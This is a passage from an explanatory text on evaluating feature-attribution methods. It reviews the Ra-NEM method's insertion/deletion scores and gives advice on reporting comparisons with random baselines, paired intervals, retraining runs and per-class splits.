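If the insertion and deletion areas measure the quality of a ranking, we can search for the ranking with the best area. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) does this for image classifiers. Its method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network that reads the classifier's internal representations and gives every pixel a score. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. The second network learns to keep the probability of the original class as high as possible. Since every k is equally likely, this amounts to maximising the average height of the insertion curve.

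They trained it on 10,000 images and tested it on 1,000 others. The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area. Insertion starts from a blurred image, and deletion uses zeros. NEMt is an earlier method that also trains a second network.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | .607 | .568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | .468 | .440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | .506 | .456 (Integrated Gradients) |
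| VGG16 | .395 | .532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16. Møller and colleagues compared the methods image by image with a paired test. Ra-NEM's lead over the runner-up did not meet their threshold for high significance (p < .001) on ResNet50 and ViT, so its clearest win is on ConvNeXt.

A higher area may not mean a better explanation, because the second network trained on blurring, zeros and noise, and the test uses the first two. This overlap is probably not the main reason for the network's success, since a version trained only with noise still scored .465 on ConvNeXt, almost as much as the full version. With Ra-NEM, the prediction also changed after less of the image was removed than with RISE or Integrated Gradients, although that test used zeros as well.

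These checks all depend on how the classifier responds to images with missing parts. A network trained to keep the probability high could learn to keep fragments that trigger the right class, whether or not the classifier relied on them in the intact image. Scoring Ra-NEM against a validated mask would help show whether this happens. If further training raised the insertion area but not the AUROC, the training would be improving the fit to the test and not the ranking. Møller and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

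When steps interact, even a perfect optimiser cannot always find one ranking that gives the best set of every size. Møller and colleagues prove that the best ranking does so if each best set contains the next smaller one. The joint model described earlier does not meet this condition, because step 7 is the best single step but steps 3 and 4 are the best pair. Restoring the steps in the order 3, 4, 7 gives outputs of .10, .70 and .90, averaging .57. The order 7, 3, 4 gives .30, .30 and .90, averaging .50. The optimiser would therefore put step 7 last, and a user who looked only at the top step would see one that does nothing by itself.

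The ranking of the older methods also changes with the test. On ConvNeXt, Integrated Gradients beat RISE by .332 to .253 in the main test. When both curves used zeros, RISE won by .267 to .191, and it also won when both used blurring or both used noise. Møller and colleagues describe the ranking as apparently stable, which holds across those three tests but not when the main test is included.

### Reporting a comparison

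A comparison should include a random order and the reverse of each method's ranking. If a method doesn't beat random, its lead over another method means little, and if reversing its ranking barely changes the score, the test is insensitive to order. The score of a single random order depends on chance, so it is better to average over many for each series. Reporting the share of series on which each method beats random also helps, since an average can hide failures like those of DeepSHAP.

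Differences between methods should be computed series by series. Suppose two methods produce these score drops:

| Series | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | .95 | .90 | .60 | .20 | .10 | .55 |
| Q | .90 | .84 | .55 | .13 | .03 | .49 |
| Difference | .05 | .06 | .05 | .07 | .07 | .06 |

If we treat the two rows as unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −.52 to .64, which is too wide to show which method is better. Most of that uncertainty comes from some series being easier to disturb than others, which affects both methods equally. The interval for the paired differences runs from .05 to .07, so P is clearly better on series like these.

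That interval applies only to the network that was tested, and more test series can't show what would happen if someone trained the network again. Suppose P's average lead on five separately trained networks is .06, .05, −.01, .08 and .02. The mean is .04, but the 95% interval across networks runs from just below zero to .08, even if each of the five figures is precise.

Explanation methods that are themselves trained need repeated runs too. Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM five more times for ResNet50 and got scores between .581 and .602. All five were below the .607 in their main results, but above RISE's .568. These runs used the same classifier, so they don't show how much the score would change with another ResNet50.

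A comparison of methods can mislead if it mixes results from different networks or conditions, or if it relies on a single condition. In one table, Møller and colleagues list Ra-NEM's score of .607 on ResNet50 beside plain gradients' average score of .294 over all four classifiers. On ResNet50 alone, plain gradients scored .396, so the gap is about a third smaller. In the study by Wei and colleagues, DeepSHAP was the best method for the transformer on the synthetic data without noise. But Shapley Value Sampling had a higher average AUCS̃top over four noise levels (.95 against .84), and DeepSHAP's standard deviation was .25.

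The results should also be split by class, because removal tests can favour one class regardless of the explanation. If P leads Q by .10 in class 0 and trails by .10 in class 1, P's overall lead is .04 when 70% of the test series belong to class 0 and zero when the classes are balanced.
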